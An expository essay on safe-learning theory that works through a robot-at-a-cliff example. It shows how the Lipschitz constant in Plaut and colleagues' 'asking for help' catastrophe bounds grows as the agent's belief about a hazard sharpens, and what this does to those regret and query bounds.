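# Why smoothness-based catastrophe guarantees weaken as an agent's model sharpens

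## Catastrophe probability, smoothness and belief

Safe learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies how an agent can learn when some mistakes are irreversible. Many of its results are guarantees, which are theorems that bound the chance of disaster under certain assumptions. One common assumption is smoothness, which means that similar situations carry similar risks. A number L limits how fast the risk may change between situations, and a larger L gives a weaker guarantee. In some settings, L is small only because the agent does not yet know where the danger begins. As the agent learns this, L grows and the guarantee weakens, even while the danger itself shrinks.

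Suppose a robot drives in a straight line towards a cliff to photograph the valley below, and the closer it stops to the edge, the better the picture. It stops x metres from the start, and the edge is θ metres from the start. If x is less than θ, the robot takes its picture and goes home; if x is greater, it falls. An old map puts the edge between 8 and 12 metres from the start and gives no reason to favour any point in that range.

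The fall is a catastrophe, meaning an error that nothing can repair afterwards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the word in this sense, largely regardless of scale, so a serious medical error or the crash of a single robotic vehicle counts. The catastrophe probability p(x) is the chance that acting in situation x causes catastrophe. The paper uses μ = 1 − p, the chance of avoiding it.

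Smoothness also needs a distance between situations. For the robot this is the number of metres between two stopping points. A richer situation becomes a list of n numbers, and the distance is then the ordinary straight-line distance between two such lists. The Lipschitz constant L, which takes its name from the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, is the smallest number for which

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

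holds for every pair of situations x and x′. It is the maximum steepness of p. If L is 0.25 per metre and the risk at 8 metres is zero, the risk at 8.4 metres is at most 0.1.

### Why a learner needs some notion of similarity

Most learning algorithms find out what works by trying it, which does not help when a mistake is irreversible. An untried action could lead to "paradise or disaster", as Plaut and colleagues put it, and an agent that learns only from its own attempts cannot tell which. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing visible beforehand distinguishes them. If action 1 leads to Heaven in one world and to Hell in an otherwise identical world,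 an agent that picks it with probability q ends up in Hell with probability 1 − q in the first and q in the second. At least one of those probabilities is a half or more, and later learning does not help because the agent cannot leave Hell.

Most of reinforcement learning theory, the study of agents that learn from reward, avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone periodically resets the agent. That assumption is more reasonable in a simulator than for a robot near a cliff. Plaut and colleagues instead rely on a mentor, a supervisor whom the agent can ask for help. Each request is called a query, and the mentor responds by showing the action they would take. For the robot, the mentor could be a surveyor on the cliff top who sees the edge and radios "advance" (one more short step) or "stop".

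A mentor alone settles little, since an agent could query at every step and never learn to act by itself. The theory therefore asks for two things as the horizon T, the number of steps over which the agent acts, grows longer. The share of steps with a query must fall towards zero, and the agent must do nearly as well as the mentor. Its shortfall is the regret. In the 2024 paper this is a difference of two products, each taken over all T steps:

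R_T = ∏ μ(x_t, m_t) − ∏ μ(x_t, a_t)

Here m_t is the mentor's action in situation x_t and a_t is the agent's. Each product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole horizon. If the mentor's chance is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.95, the regret is 0.04.

Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average regret per step vanish. That standard is far too lax for avoiding catastrophe. An agent with a 99% chance of surviving each step looks good on average, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 2 in 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret over the horizon to go to zero.

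To query rarely, the agent has to carry advice from one situation to another, and this is where L enters their theorems. They assume local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where m(x) is the mentor's action for x and the double bars stand for distance. Using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two. So an agent near an old query can reuse the answer at a limited cost, and an agent far from all of them should ask.

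Local generalization is closely related to the Lipschitz condition. Suppose that μ has Lipschitz constant L for every fixed action, and that the mentor always picks the safest action. Moving from x′ to x then changes μ for any fixed action by at most L times the distance between them. At x′, the mentor's action for x′ is at least as safe as the mentor's action for x, so at x it can be worse by at most twice that amount. Local generalization therefore holds with constant 2L, as Plaut and colleagues prove. It can fail with a poor mentor, who may recommend a bad action at one point and a good one right beside it, however gradually μ varies.

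### A sharp edge, blurred by uncertainty

If the edge is at exactly 10 metres, p is 0 at every point short of 10 metres and 1 at every point beyond. Between 9.99 and 10.01 metres, p rises by 1 over two centimetres, a rate of 50 per metre. Between 9.999 and 10.001 metres, the rate is 500 per metre. The rate increases without limit for closer pairs of points on either side of the edge, so no finite L can bound it.

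Local generalization also fails if the surveyor radios "advance" right up to the last safe point, because a robot that reuses the answer slightly farther on falls. If the surveyor instead calls "stop" a metre early, an old "advance" remains safe for up to a metre beyond where the robot received it, and L = 1 per metre is enough despite the sharp edge. With a margin of 10 centimetres, L is 10 per metre. A robot that gains by going close to the edge does better with the smaller margin.

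If the robot is again uncertain where the edge is, its belief before any evidence arrives is a prior, a probability distribution over the edge's possible positions. Here the prior comes from the map and gives equal weight to every point between 8 and 12 metres. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the positions that fit evidence such as a laser reading, and the result is the posterior. The posterior's standard deviation, called the posterior width s, measures how uncertain the robot is about the edge's position. An even spread over 4 metres has a standard deviation of 4/√12, or about 1.15 metres.

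By the robot's own lights, the chance of falling at x is the chance that the edge lies short of x:

p(x) = Pr(θ < x | data)

This is an average over many possible worlds. In each world p jumps from 0 to 1 at a different place, so the average rises gradually, from 0 at 8 metres to 0.25 at 9, 0.5 at 10 and 1 at 12. Its slope at any point equals the probability density of the belief there, so L is the peak density, 0.25 per metre. Averaging smooths the surveyor's advice in the same way. Reusing an "advance" farther on is fatal only if the last safe point lies between the two places, and the chance of that is at most 0.25 for each metre between them. Local generalization therefore holds with L = 0.25 when averaged over belief, although with the surveyor who goes right up to the edge it fails in every individual world.

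Suppose next that a laser reading narrows the belief to the stretch between 9.8 and 10.2 metres. The ramp now climbs from 0 to 1 within 40 centimetres, so L is 2.5 per metre, ten times its former value. L can also rise without an instrument reading. A robot that relies on the map alone and reaches 9 metres without falling can rule out an edge anywhere short of that point, which leaves 3 metres of uncertainty and raises L from 0.25 to a third per metre.

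The reading makes the robot safer, lowering the risk it assigns to stopping at 9.5 metres from 0.375 to zero. But a bound that uses only L gets looser. The risk at 8 metres is zero under both beliefs, so the risk at 8.4 metres is at most L × 0.4. With the old L, this bound is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which is exactly the risk under the old belief. With the new L, it is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, which is vacuous because it allows any probability, even though the robot now believes the risk there is zero.

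### Can a better description remove the jump?

Plaut and colleagues (2025) address the worry about thresholds with an X-ray example. They say that a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump for every spot over 3 mm, local generalization might fail for an encoding that records size as a single number, but they argue that a more nuanced encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. They concede that local generalization may also fail where states record only physical orientation, which is close to the robot's case.

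For the cliff, the nuanced encoding could have a second coordinate, 0 on the safe side of the edge and 1 beyond it. The points 9.99 and 10.01 would then lie about 1 apart, and L = 1 would be enough. But filling in that coordinate requires knowing where the edge is. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent needs neither the encoding nor the value of L, only an oracle that returns the distance to the nearest relevant query. The oracle seems to need the same knowledge, though, because it has to measure distance in the encoding that separates safe from fatal. They liken this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem.

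In the X-ray case, the risk of a 3 mm spot is an average over many patients who differ in ways the image does not record. A description that included those differences would push each patient's probability towards 0 or 1. More detail can separate dangerous cases from safe ones, as intended in the reply, but it can also remove the averaging that made the risk change gradually.

### Objective chance and subjective belief

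Whether L changes with learning depends on what kind of probability p is. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on gravel, so that when it aims for x it stops anywhere within half a metre of x, with equal probability. The robot knows to the millimetre that the edge is at 10 metres. Aiming for 9.5 is safe, aiming for 10 is fatal half the time, and aiming for 10.5 is always fatal. The risk rises from 0 to 1 over one metre, so L is 1 per metre. Here p is an objective probability, fixed by randomness in the world. Better tyres might change it, but further study of the cliff would not.

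Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, makes the corresponding distinction between irreducible uncertainty, such as that of a coin flip, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A real robot has both. Slip and ignorance together blur the edge, and the combined ramp is never steeper than slip alone would make it. As the robot learns, L rises from 0.25 per metre towards a limit of 1 per metre.

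The theorems on asking for help fit the objective reading better. In the 2025 work, Plaut and colleagues write that nobody ever observes the "true probability of catastrophe", only whether catastrophe occurred. An agent could observe its own belief, so this probability must be something else. Their L is also a fixed constant, and when they extend the result from safety to reward, they impose it on the environment's transition probabilities. The 2024 paper presents local generalization as an alternative to Bayesian inference, so its argument contains no posterior from which L could come.

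On this reading, learning does not change L and the theorems hold as written, but they cover fewer worlds. Without randomness in the world itself, p is always 0 or 1, and a finite L then depends on the mentor keeping a margin. The extension to reward requires more. It measures the gap between two actions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. That distance is always 1 between two certain and different outcomes, so the surveyor's margin does not help in a world without chance, because "advance" and "stop" leave the robot in different places. Plaut thinks assumptions of this sort are justified in many contexts but probably not in all, and lists the question of when they hold as future work.

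Some of the informal wording suggests that the probability is a belief. Plaut and colleagues explain that if the mentor called an action safe in a nearby state, it is "probably (but not certainly)" safe in the current one. Where the edge is fixed and nothing slips, "probably" can only describe what somebody believes. On this reading, the theorems could be applied even to a world full of hard edges, because an agent that does not know where the edges are will estimate a risk that changes gradually, which makes L finite. The map and its ramp are an example, but that L holds only for the belief the agent has at that moment. After the laser reading, the same argument gives a different L.

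Subjective probabilities like these can still be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events occur. If 1,000 robots each approach a different cliff, with the edges spread evenly between 8 and 12 metres, and every robot stops at 8.2 metres, about 50 will fall, as the ramp predicts. At any single cliff, though, the position of the edge already determines, before the robot sets out, whether stopping at 8.2 metres is safe.

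If smoothness depends on the agent's beliefs, L can grow with every observation, perhaps faster than the rest of the bound improves. Theorems that contain L treat it as a constant, so it is unclear what they still guarantee in that case. It is also unclear whether any guarantee against catastrophe holds once the agent knows the edge exactly, because no finite L then exists.

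## Calculating how steepness grows as the edge is located

For the map's even belief, L equalled the peak density. The same holds for a belief of any shape. Take a stopping point x and a second one, x′, a little farther on. Only an edge between the two makes x safe and x′ fatal, so

p(x′) − p(x) = Pr(x < θ < x′ | data)

On a graph, this probability is the area under the posterior density f between x and x′. The area cannot exceed the distance x′ − x times the greatest height of f, so L is at most that height. L is no smaller either, because a very narrow strip at the peak has an area of almost exactly its width times the peak. Hence

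L = max f

and L grows exactly as fast as the peak of the belief rises. If the belief puts any positive share of its weight on one exact position, p jumps there and L is infinite.

The narrower a belief is, the taller its density must be, since the area under the density is always 1. *Concentration functions and entropy bounds for discrete log-concave distributions* (Bobkov, Marsiglietti and Melbourne, 2020) recalls a short proof that L is at least 1/(s√12), or 0.289/s, whatever the shape of the belief. Consider the probability that θ lies at least z metres from its mean. This probability is 1 at z = 0 and falls by at most 2L per metre, because the interval around the mean grows at both ends and the density at each end is at most L. The variance, s², is therefore at least 1/(12L²), which gives the bound on L. L equals its minimum only when the belief is spread evenly, like the one from the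 map. For a normal distribution, L is 1/(s√(2π)), or 0.399/s.

L has an upper limit only if the distribution has a regular shape. For log-concave distributions, a single-peaked class that includes the uniform, normal and exponential distributions, L is at most 1/s. Bobkov and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for positions on a grid, and the limit for a continuous line follows as the grid gets finer.

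With an irregular belief, L can be large while the robot is still very unsure. Suppose the robot gives a 10% chance to a rumour that the edge lies within one particular millimetre near the middle of the range, and otherwise trusts the map. The posterior width is still more than a metre, but the density over that millimetre is about 100 per metre, so L is also about 100. If a surveyor then checks the rumour, there is a 90% chance that it is refuted and L falls to 0.25, and a 10% chance that it is confirmed and L rises to 1,000. The expected value of L after the check is therefore still about 100.

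New data can therefore sometimes lower L, but according to the robot's own beliefs, they never lower it on average. Averaged over all the data the robot might receive, the new density at the point where the old density peaked equals the old density there, and the new peak is always at least as high as the new density at that point.

### Noisy measurements

Suppose the robot's laser rangefinder makes independent errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation r. When a reading puts the edge at y, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief at each position θ by exp(−(y − θ)²/2r²). Over N readings the exponents add up. If the robot had no initial preference among positions, the result is a bell curve centred on the average reading, with

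s = r/√N and L = 0.399 √N / r

For r = 1 metre, L is 0.40 per metre after one reading, 4.0 after 100 and 40 after 10,000. Doubling L takes four times as many readings.

Prior knowledge matters only at the start. A bell-shaped prior with the same standard deviation as the map's, 1.15 metres, adds as much information as three quarters of a reading. It raises L from 0.40 to 0.53 after the first reading, but by less than half a per cent after 100 readings.

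The square root can also appear when the errors are not normal. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews the theorem that generalises this result. The theorem applies when the observations are independent, the number of unknowns is fixed, the model contains the truth and has a smooth likelihood, and the prior density is continuous near the true value and positive there. As N grows, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/(N·I). The Fisher information, I, measures how well a single observation distinguishes neighbouring values of θ. For the laser, I is 1/r². In general, L is about 0.399 √(N·I).

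The theorem concerns the probabilities of events, whereas L is the peak height of a density. Those probabilities are enough to set a lower limit on L, because an interval of width h that holds probability P must have a density of at least P/h somewhere. An upper limit needs more information, because a very thin spike could raise the peak while adding almost no probability.

L grows faster with some noisy data. *A semi-parametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem at rate n^(−3/2) for frequency estimation* (2026) proves that the posterior for the unknown frequency of a repeating signal narrows in proportion to N^(−3/2). A small error in the frequency puts the predicted signal farther out of step with every cycle, so late observations are more informative than early ones. If a machine breaks above an unknown frequency and can learn that frequency from such a signal, 100 times the data would make L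 1,000 times as large.

### Exact answers

Suppose next that the surveyor can always say correctly whether a marked point lies on solid ground. The robot then knows that the edge lies in the segment between the farthest point known to be safe and the nearest point known to be fatal. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) describes learning a threshold this way, with each answer about a point inside the segment ruling out everything on one side of that point. If the prior is uniform over a length D, the posterior stays uniform over the remaining segment, and L is one divided by that segment's length.

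N points marked at random divide D into N + 1 gaps. The edge falls in a gap of length G with probability G/D, and L is then 1/G. Each gap contributes (G/D) × (1/G) = 1/D to the average, so the average L is exactly (N + 1)/D. For the map's 4 metres and 99 points, the average is 25 per metre. A single run can give quite a different L, because the gaps vary in length and a long one is more likely to contain the edge.

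The same rate can appear without a surveyor if the data stop at the edge. Suppose tufts of grass grow at random on the solid ground, right up to the drop. The edge must lie beyond the farthest tuft, but probably not far beyond it. *Semiparametric posterior limits under local asymptotic exponentiality* (2012) proves that, for data with this kind of boundary, the posterior approaches an exponential distribution with rate Nλ, where λ is the density of the data at the boundary. The peak of an exponential distribution equals its rate, so with 100 tufts spread evenly over 10 metres of ground, λ is 0.1 per metre and L is about 10.

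The robot learns much faster if it chooses the points itself. By asking about the middle of the remaining segment each time, it halves the segment with every answer, and

L = 2^N / D

L reaches 256 per metre after ten questions and 262,144 after twenty. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), log₂(m) + 1 labels in a binary search match m labels at random points, so 11 binary-search labels match 1,024 random ones.

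Asking about the middle of the segment always doubles L, and asking about any other point along it still doubles L on average. For example, if the robot asks about a point 1% of the way along, L rises a hundredfold with probability 1% and by about 1% otherwise.

The table gives L per metre for the three ways of learning, with r = 1 metre and D = 4 metres.

| Observations, N | Noisy readings | Exact answers at random points (average) | Bisection with exact answers |
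|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 256 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 262,144 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 25 | 3 × 10²⁹ |

No real cliff could produce the last figure, because the segment remaining after twenty bisections is about 4 micrometres long and rock does not have an edge that sharp.

### Steepness measured in bits

Alcorta (2026), in *A sharp density bound for infinite convolutions*, uses a measure of uncertainty called min-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the peak density. With logarithms to base 2, this makes

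L = 2^(−min-entropy)

An even spread over 1 metre has a min-entropy of zero. A spread over the map's 4 metres has 2 bits, which gives L = 0.25, and one over 40 centimetres has −1.3 bits, which gives L = 2.5. (Negative values only mean that the stretch is shorter than the unit of length.) Every bit of min-entropy the robot loses doubles L. Bisection removes N bits in N questions. N exact answers at random points remove about log₂ N bits, and going from one noisy reading to N removes half of log₂ N bits.

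Information theory more often uses Shannon entropy, which averages the logarithm over the whole belief instead of taking it at the peak. *Concentration of information content for convex measures* (2015) notes that, by Jensen's inequality, min-entropy never exceeds Shannon entropy for any density. L is therefore at least 2^(−Shannon entropy), so data that keep lowering the Shannon entropy must eventually raise L.

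This helps with a surveyor who sometimes makes mistakes. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, calculate how much each answer can teach. If a fraction ε of the answers is wrong, the best possible questioning lowers the expected Shannon entropy by

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits per question. Exact answers are worth one bit each, and answers that are wrong 10% of the time are worth 0.53 bits.

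The robot gets this full value by always asking about the median of its belief, the point with half the probability on either side. This method is called probabilistic bisection. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) gives its updating rule. For a surveyor who is right 90% of the time, the robot multiplies its density by 1.8 on the side where the surveyor places the edge and by 0.2 on the other side. With exact answers the factors are 2 and 0. One answer can therefore raise L by a factor of at most 1.8. The entropy calculation implies that, over a long run, L typically doubles at least once every two answers, so it still grows exponentially, though more slowly than with exact answers.

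Exponential growth depends on answers that stay reliable right up to the edge. In haze, a surveyor may easily judge which side of the edge a point 2 metres away is on, but do hardly better than a coin toss for a point 2 centimetres away. Frazier and colleagues therefore repeat each question until the answers clearly favour one side. The number of repeats grows as the points get closer to the edge, roughly fourfold for each halving of the distance if the surveyor's advantage over a coin toss shrinks in proportion to the distance. They prove that the error in locating the edge then shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the total number of questions, but by their analysis no faster. In haze, steepness therefore grows at roughly the same rate with bisection as with noisy readings.

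### Why no choice of prior avoids the growth

A designer might look for a prior that keeps L small however much the robot learns. No such prior exists if the robot is to locate the edge. Suppose the robot believes that the risk is at most δ at one point and at least 1 − δ at another point a distance w away. Between them the risk rises by at least 1 − 2δ, and by the definition of L it rises by at most L·w. Therefore

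L ≥ (1 − 2δ)/w

If a robot is 99% sure that it is safe at one point and 99% sure that it would fall at another point 10 centimetres away, then δ is 0.01, w is 0.1 metres and L is at least 9.8 per metre.

Only a belief that climbs in a straight line between the two points reaches this minimum. A bell curve climbs from 1% to 99% over 4.65 standard deviations, so fitting that climb within 10 centimetres requires a standard deviation s of about 2.1 centimetres, which makes L nearly 19 per metre. Reaching that s takes about 2,160 readings if each has a measurement error of 1 metre. Bisection needs six questions to narrow the map's 4 metres to less than 10 centimetres, which brings L to 16 per metre.

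If a prior held L at 1 per metre, the robot's estimate of the risk would take at least 98 centimetres to rise from 1% to 99%. A prior can therefore delay the growth of L only by keeping the robot uncertain about where the edge is for longer. Changing units does not help either, because a bound uses the product of L and the distance. In centimetres, L is 0.098 instead of 9.8, but the distance is 10 instead of 0.1.

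The proof doesn't use Bayes' rule, so it applies to any system that assigns a risk to each situation, including a trained neural network that gives 1% at one point and 99% at another nearby. It also applies when each situation is described by n numbers, with w as the straight-line distance.

### The ceiling set by execution noise

Randomness in where the robot stops, like the slipping on gravel, puts a ceiling on L. Suppose that this execution error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation τ and is independent of everything the robot knows about the edge. For an edge at a known position, the risk as a function of the aim is then a smooth S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is 0.399/τ. If the robot is unsure of the position, its believed risk is an average of such curves, and an average of slopes cannot exceed the largest of them. Whatever the robot learns about the edge,

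L ≤ 0.399/τ

If the uncertainty about the edge is also bell-shaped, the two variances add, and L is 0.399/√(s² + τ²). When τ is 10 centimetres, L cannot exceed 4.0 per metre. With a measurement error of 1 metre, L is 2.8 after 100 readings, compared with 4.0 if τ were zero. After 10,000 readings it is 3.97, compared with 40, and further readings hardly change it.

The ceiling holds for any pattern of ravines and ledges, not just a single edge. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) restates a lemma that limits the slope of any function with values between 0 and 1, in any number of dimensions, after it is averaged over normal noise. Applied to risk, the limit at each point depends on the risk there. It is 0.399/τ where the risk is 50%, but only 0.027/τ, about fifteen times lower, where the risk is 1%. An agent that stays where the risk is low therefore faces a much gentler slope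 than L allows.

Execution noise gives a ceiling on steepness only if the error has a density with a finite peak. For a single edge, that peak is the ceiling. If, for example, the wheels either grip perfectly or skid by exactly half a metre, the risk still jumps, but in two places instead of one. Several disturbances can together give a ceiling even if none does alone. Alcorta constructs sequences of independent random quantities, each with an infinitely high density at one point, whose sum has a bounded density.

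Engineers sometimes add noise to obtain smoothness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes randomized smoothing, a defence for neural networks in which a program adds normal noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote over the classifications. This guarantees, at a chosen level of confidence, that small changes to the input will not alter the outcome. The noise in that method affects only a calculation. Adding noise to the robot's wheels would also lower L, but it would make the robot less safe. A robot that stops exactly 10 centimetres short of a known edge never falls, but one that aims for the same point with τ = 10 centimetres falls 16% of the time.

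The ceiling on steepness stays fixed only if the noise does. If a robot learns to correct for its own skidding, τ falls and the ceiling rises in proportion to 1/τ.

### Confidence that the data do not justify

The formula for L does not include the true position of the edge, so L grows with the robot's confidence whether or not the evidence supports it. If a fault writes the same laser reading to the robot's memory 100 times and the robot treats each copy as a new measurement, L rises from 0.40 to 4.0 per metre, although the robot has learned nothing since the first reading.

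A systematic error has a similar effect. If every reading puts the edge 30 centimetres too far away, 10,000 readings still narrow the belief to a width of 1 centimetre and raise L to 40 per metre. But the belief centres on 10.3 metres and the edge is at 10, so the robot considers 10.2 metres perfectly safe and would fall if it stopped there.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem has a version for wrong models, which *Variational bagging* (2025) credits to Kleijn and van der Vaart. The posterior still approaches a bell curve that narrows as data accumulate. Bochkina explains that, under suitable conditions, the curve centres on the value at which the wrong model comes closest to the true distribution of the data, but its width generally doesn't match the actual scatter of the estimate. If the robot assumes a measurement error of 1 metre and the real error is 3 metres, its belief after 100 readings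 has a width of 10 centimetres, while the average of those readings typically misses by 30 centimetres. L is then 4.0 per metre, but it would be only 1.3 if the robot assumed the correct error.

A robot can also overestimate its measurement error, which makes L smaller than its data would support and keeps the robot farther from the edge than necessary. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that a wrong model can produce ranges that are too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution. L alone does not show whether a belief is well founded or overconfident, and overconfidence can be fatal. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2020) also finds that a posterior becomes more sensitive to errors in the prior and the likelihood as it concentrates.

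## Theorems for learners that ask for help, with a growing constant

Applying the theorems on asking for help requires a value for L. Plaut and colleagues proved the first of these theorems in the 2024 paper. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the 2025 work, derives more general ones. In both papers, the bound on regret is L times a quantity that shrinks as the horizon T gets longer. Regret therefore goes to zero when L is fixed, but when L grows, the bound guarantees this only if the other quantity shrinks faster than L grows.

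To make the setting hard for the agent, an adversary, an imagined opponent who knows what has happened so far, presents a new situation at each step. The agent then acts or queries the mentor, who follows a fixed policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. For the robot at the cliff, this class could be all rules of the form "advance up to some point, stop beyond it".

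### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent runs a standard online learner, which works well when no mistake is catastrophic. At each step the learner proposes an action, and the agent checks whether the situation is familiar enough to trust the proposal.

Suppose the learner proposes "advance" at 9.3 metres. The agent finds the nearest place where it previously asked for help and the surveyor said "advance". If that place is within a distance ε, the agent advances. Otherwise it asks the surveyor, copies the answer and stores it. If ε is 10 centimetres, an "advance" stored at 9.25 metres is close enough, but one at 9.1 metres is not. A "stop" stored at 9.29 metres doesn't count, because it is no evidence that advancing is safe.

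The learner also needs training data, so it makes about k extra queries at random times over the whole horizon. If the situation is familiar when one of these queries is made, the agent uses the answer only for training and still takes the action the learner proposed.

### Why mistakes are few and cheap

A mistake here is a step where the learner's proposal differs from the mentor's action. The proof bounds the loss from each mistake, then the number of mistakes, and finally the number of queries.

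When the agent acts without copying the mentor, it takes an action that the mentor chose in some situation within ε of the current one. By local generalization, this lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lε. If L is 1 per metre and ε is a millimetre, the chance falls by at most 0.001.

The limit on the number of mistakes comes from ordinary learning theory, where regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best policy in the class. The mentor's policy is in the class and never disagrees with the mentor, so the best policy makes no mistakes and the learner's regret equals its number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues first suppose that the learner sees the mentor's action at every step. They replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and choose each action by a weighted vote of the listed policies, with less weight for those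 that have been wrong. The number of mistakes then grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies listed. If the learner sees the mentor's action at only k of the T steps, the limit is T/k times as large, because there may be T/k mistakes in total for each one made at those k steps.

Costs add up at worst. Twenty mistakes that each cost 0.001 lower the chance of surviving the whole horizon by at most 0.02, so

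regret ≤ L × ε × (expected number of mistakes)

A smaller ε makes this smaller, but it also makes more situations unfamiliar. The agent makes some queries because a situation is unfamiliar, even though the learner's proposal was right. Any two of these queries with the same answer are more than ε apart, since otherwise the earlier answer would have made the later query unnecessary. Only so many points fit into a bounded space at that spacing, so the number of these queries is at most of order 1/ε^n in n dimensions. With ε at 10 centimetres, about 40 points fit along a 4-metre line, on the order of 1,600 in a square with 4-metre sides, and on the order of 10¹⁶ in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length. Queries where the learner's proposal was wrong can be closer together, but the limit on mistakes also limits their number.

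### The published bounds

Plaut and colleagues choose k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions. The result is

regret of order L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

queries of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + diamⁿ)

Here diam is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. The regret is additive (it sums the shortfalls over all steps), but the same argument also bounds the difference of products from the 2024 paper.

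The number d measures how rich the class of policies is. In the main version of the theorem, it is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions. For a single edge, d = 1, because the class contains both a policy that advances at a given point and one that stops there, but no policy that stops at 9 metres and advances at 10.

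This version also requires σ-smooth inputs. The adversary may choose only the distribution of the next situation, and that distribution's density must be at most 1/σ times that of a fixed baseline. Without that limit, d has to be the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. For a single edge that number is infinite, because the adversary can keep presenting the middle of the remaining segment and declaring every guess wrong.

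In one dimension, the regret falls as T^(−1/4) and the number of queries grows as T^(3/4). Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the regret takes a horizon 16 times as long in one dimension and about four million times as long in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that an initial set of data would help because the agent would not need to cover the whole space with queries.

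For a single edge in one dimension, with evenly spread inputs and a million steps, the constants in the proofs allow roughly 750 mistakes. With ε at 0.001 and L at only 1, the bound on regret is already about 0.75.

In the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the regret falls somewhat faster, as T^(−1/(2n+1)), but the number of queries also grows faster, as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). L again multiplies the regret. It also multiplies the 2026 paper's bound on lost reward, which is at most about T times the bound on catastrophe.

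### One L for every step

The theorems allow μ, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, to change from step to step. Plaut and colleagues say in a footnote that this is not central to their problem and that they allow it because the same proof works. But the local generalization inequality must hold at every step with the same L. If the steepness rises from 1 to 1,000 during the run, L must be set to 1,000 for the whole run.

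One could instead weight each mistake by the steepness at the step where it happens. That would help if the mistakes came early, but the proof limits only their number, and an adversary can delay them until the end. Even a favourable pattern improves the bound only slightly. Suppose the steepness at step t is √t and the chance of a mistake falls in proportion to 1/t. Over a million steps, the weighted total is then about a seventh of what it would be if every mistake were weighted by the final steepness. This removes a logarithm from the bound and leaves the power of T unchanged.

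### If the probability is a belief

If μ is the agent's belief, the regret is the shortfall that the agent itself expects. Among many robots with calibrated beliefs, it would match the actual difference in the share that fall. A small regret in this sense does not protect a robot whose laser always errs by 30 centimetres.

The robot also has to update its belief during the run. Suppose it trusts the map and stops at 8.2 metres on 100 successive days, with a believed risk of 5% on the first day. If it survives the first day it will survive all the others, so its chance of surviving all 100 is 95%. Multiplying the daily survival chances gives 95% only if the robot updates its belief after the first stop. If it still assumes a 5% risk every day, the product is 0.6%. Each such update can raise L.

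A more serious difficulty is that the mentor may know more than the agent. Suppose the edge is at 10 metres and the surveyor can see it, while the robot has only the map. The surveyor says "advance" at 9.99 metres and "stop" at 10.01. By the robot's belief, advancing at 9.99 metres carries a risk of about a half and stopping carries none. Two answers given 2 centimetres apart therefore differ by a half in believed safety, which requires an L of at least 25 per metre, and closer pairs require more. The believed risk of advancing rises by only 0.25 per metre. That slope would imply local generalization if the mentor always chose the safest action according to the robot's belief, but a surveyor who can see the edge does not always do so.

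Averaging over all the worlds the robot considers possible makes the inequality true again, with L = 0.25, but then the proof no longer works. If the surveyor goes right up to the last safe point, every mistaken "advance" is fatal. The small quantity Lε is then the probability of a mistake on a given step rather than the harm a mistake does, so it has to be summed over all T steps instead of over the few mistakes. To keep that sum below 0.01 over a million steps, ε would have to be 40 nanometres, and the limit on queries would be far greater than the number of steps. So the agent's uncertainty about where a hard edge is does not make the theorems apply to it.

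The theorems do apply to a hard edge if the mentor keeps a margin, and L is then one divided by the margin. Better knowledge can raise this L too. A surveyor who has only noisy readings might stop three posterior widths short of the best estimate of the edge. After T readings with measurement error r, the margin is about 3r/√T, so L grows as √T. L is constant within each run, as the theorem requires, but it is larger for longer missions with better-informed surveyors.

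### How fast L may grow

Neither paper covers an L that depends on the horizon. The calculation below substitutes L = T^a into their bounds, for some number a.

With the published choice of k and ε, the regret is of order T^(a − 1/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, so it goes to zero only if a is less than 1/(2n+2). In one dimension, a must be less than 1/4, so a constant that grows like √T grows too fast.

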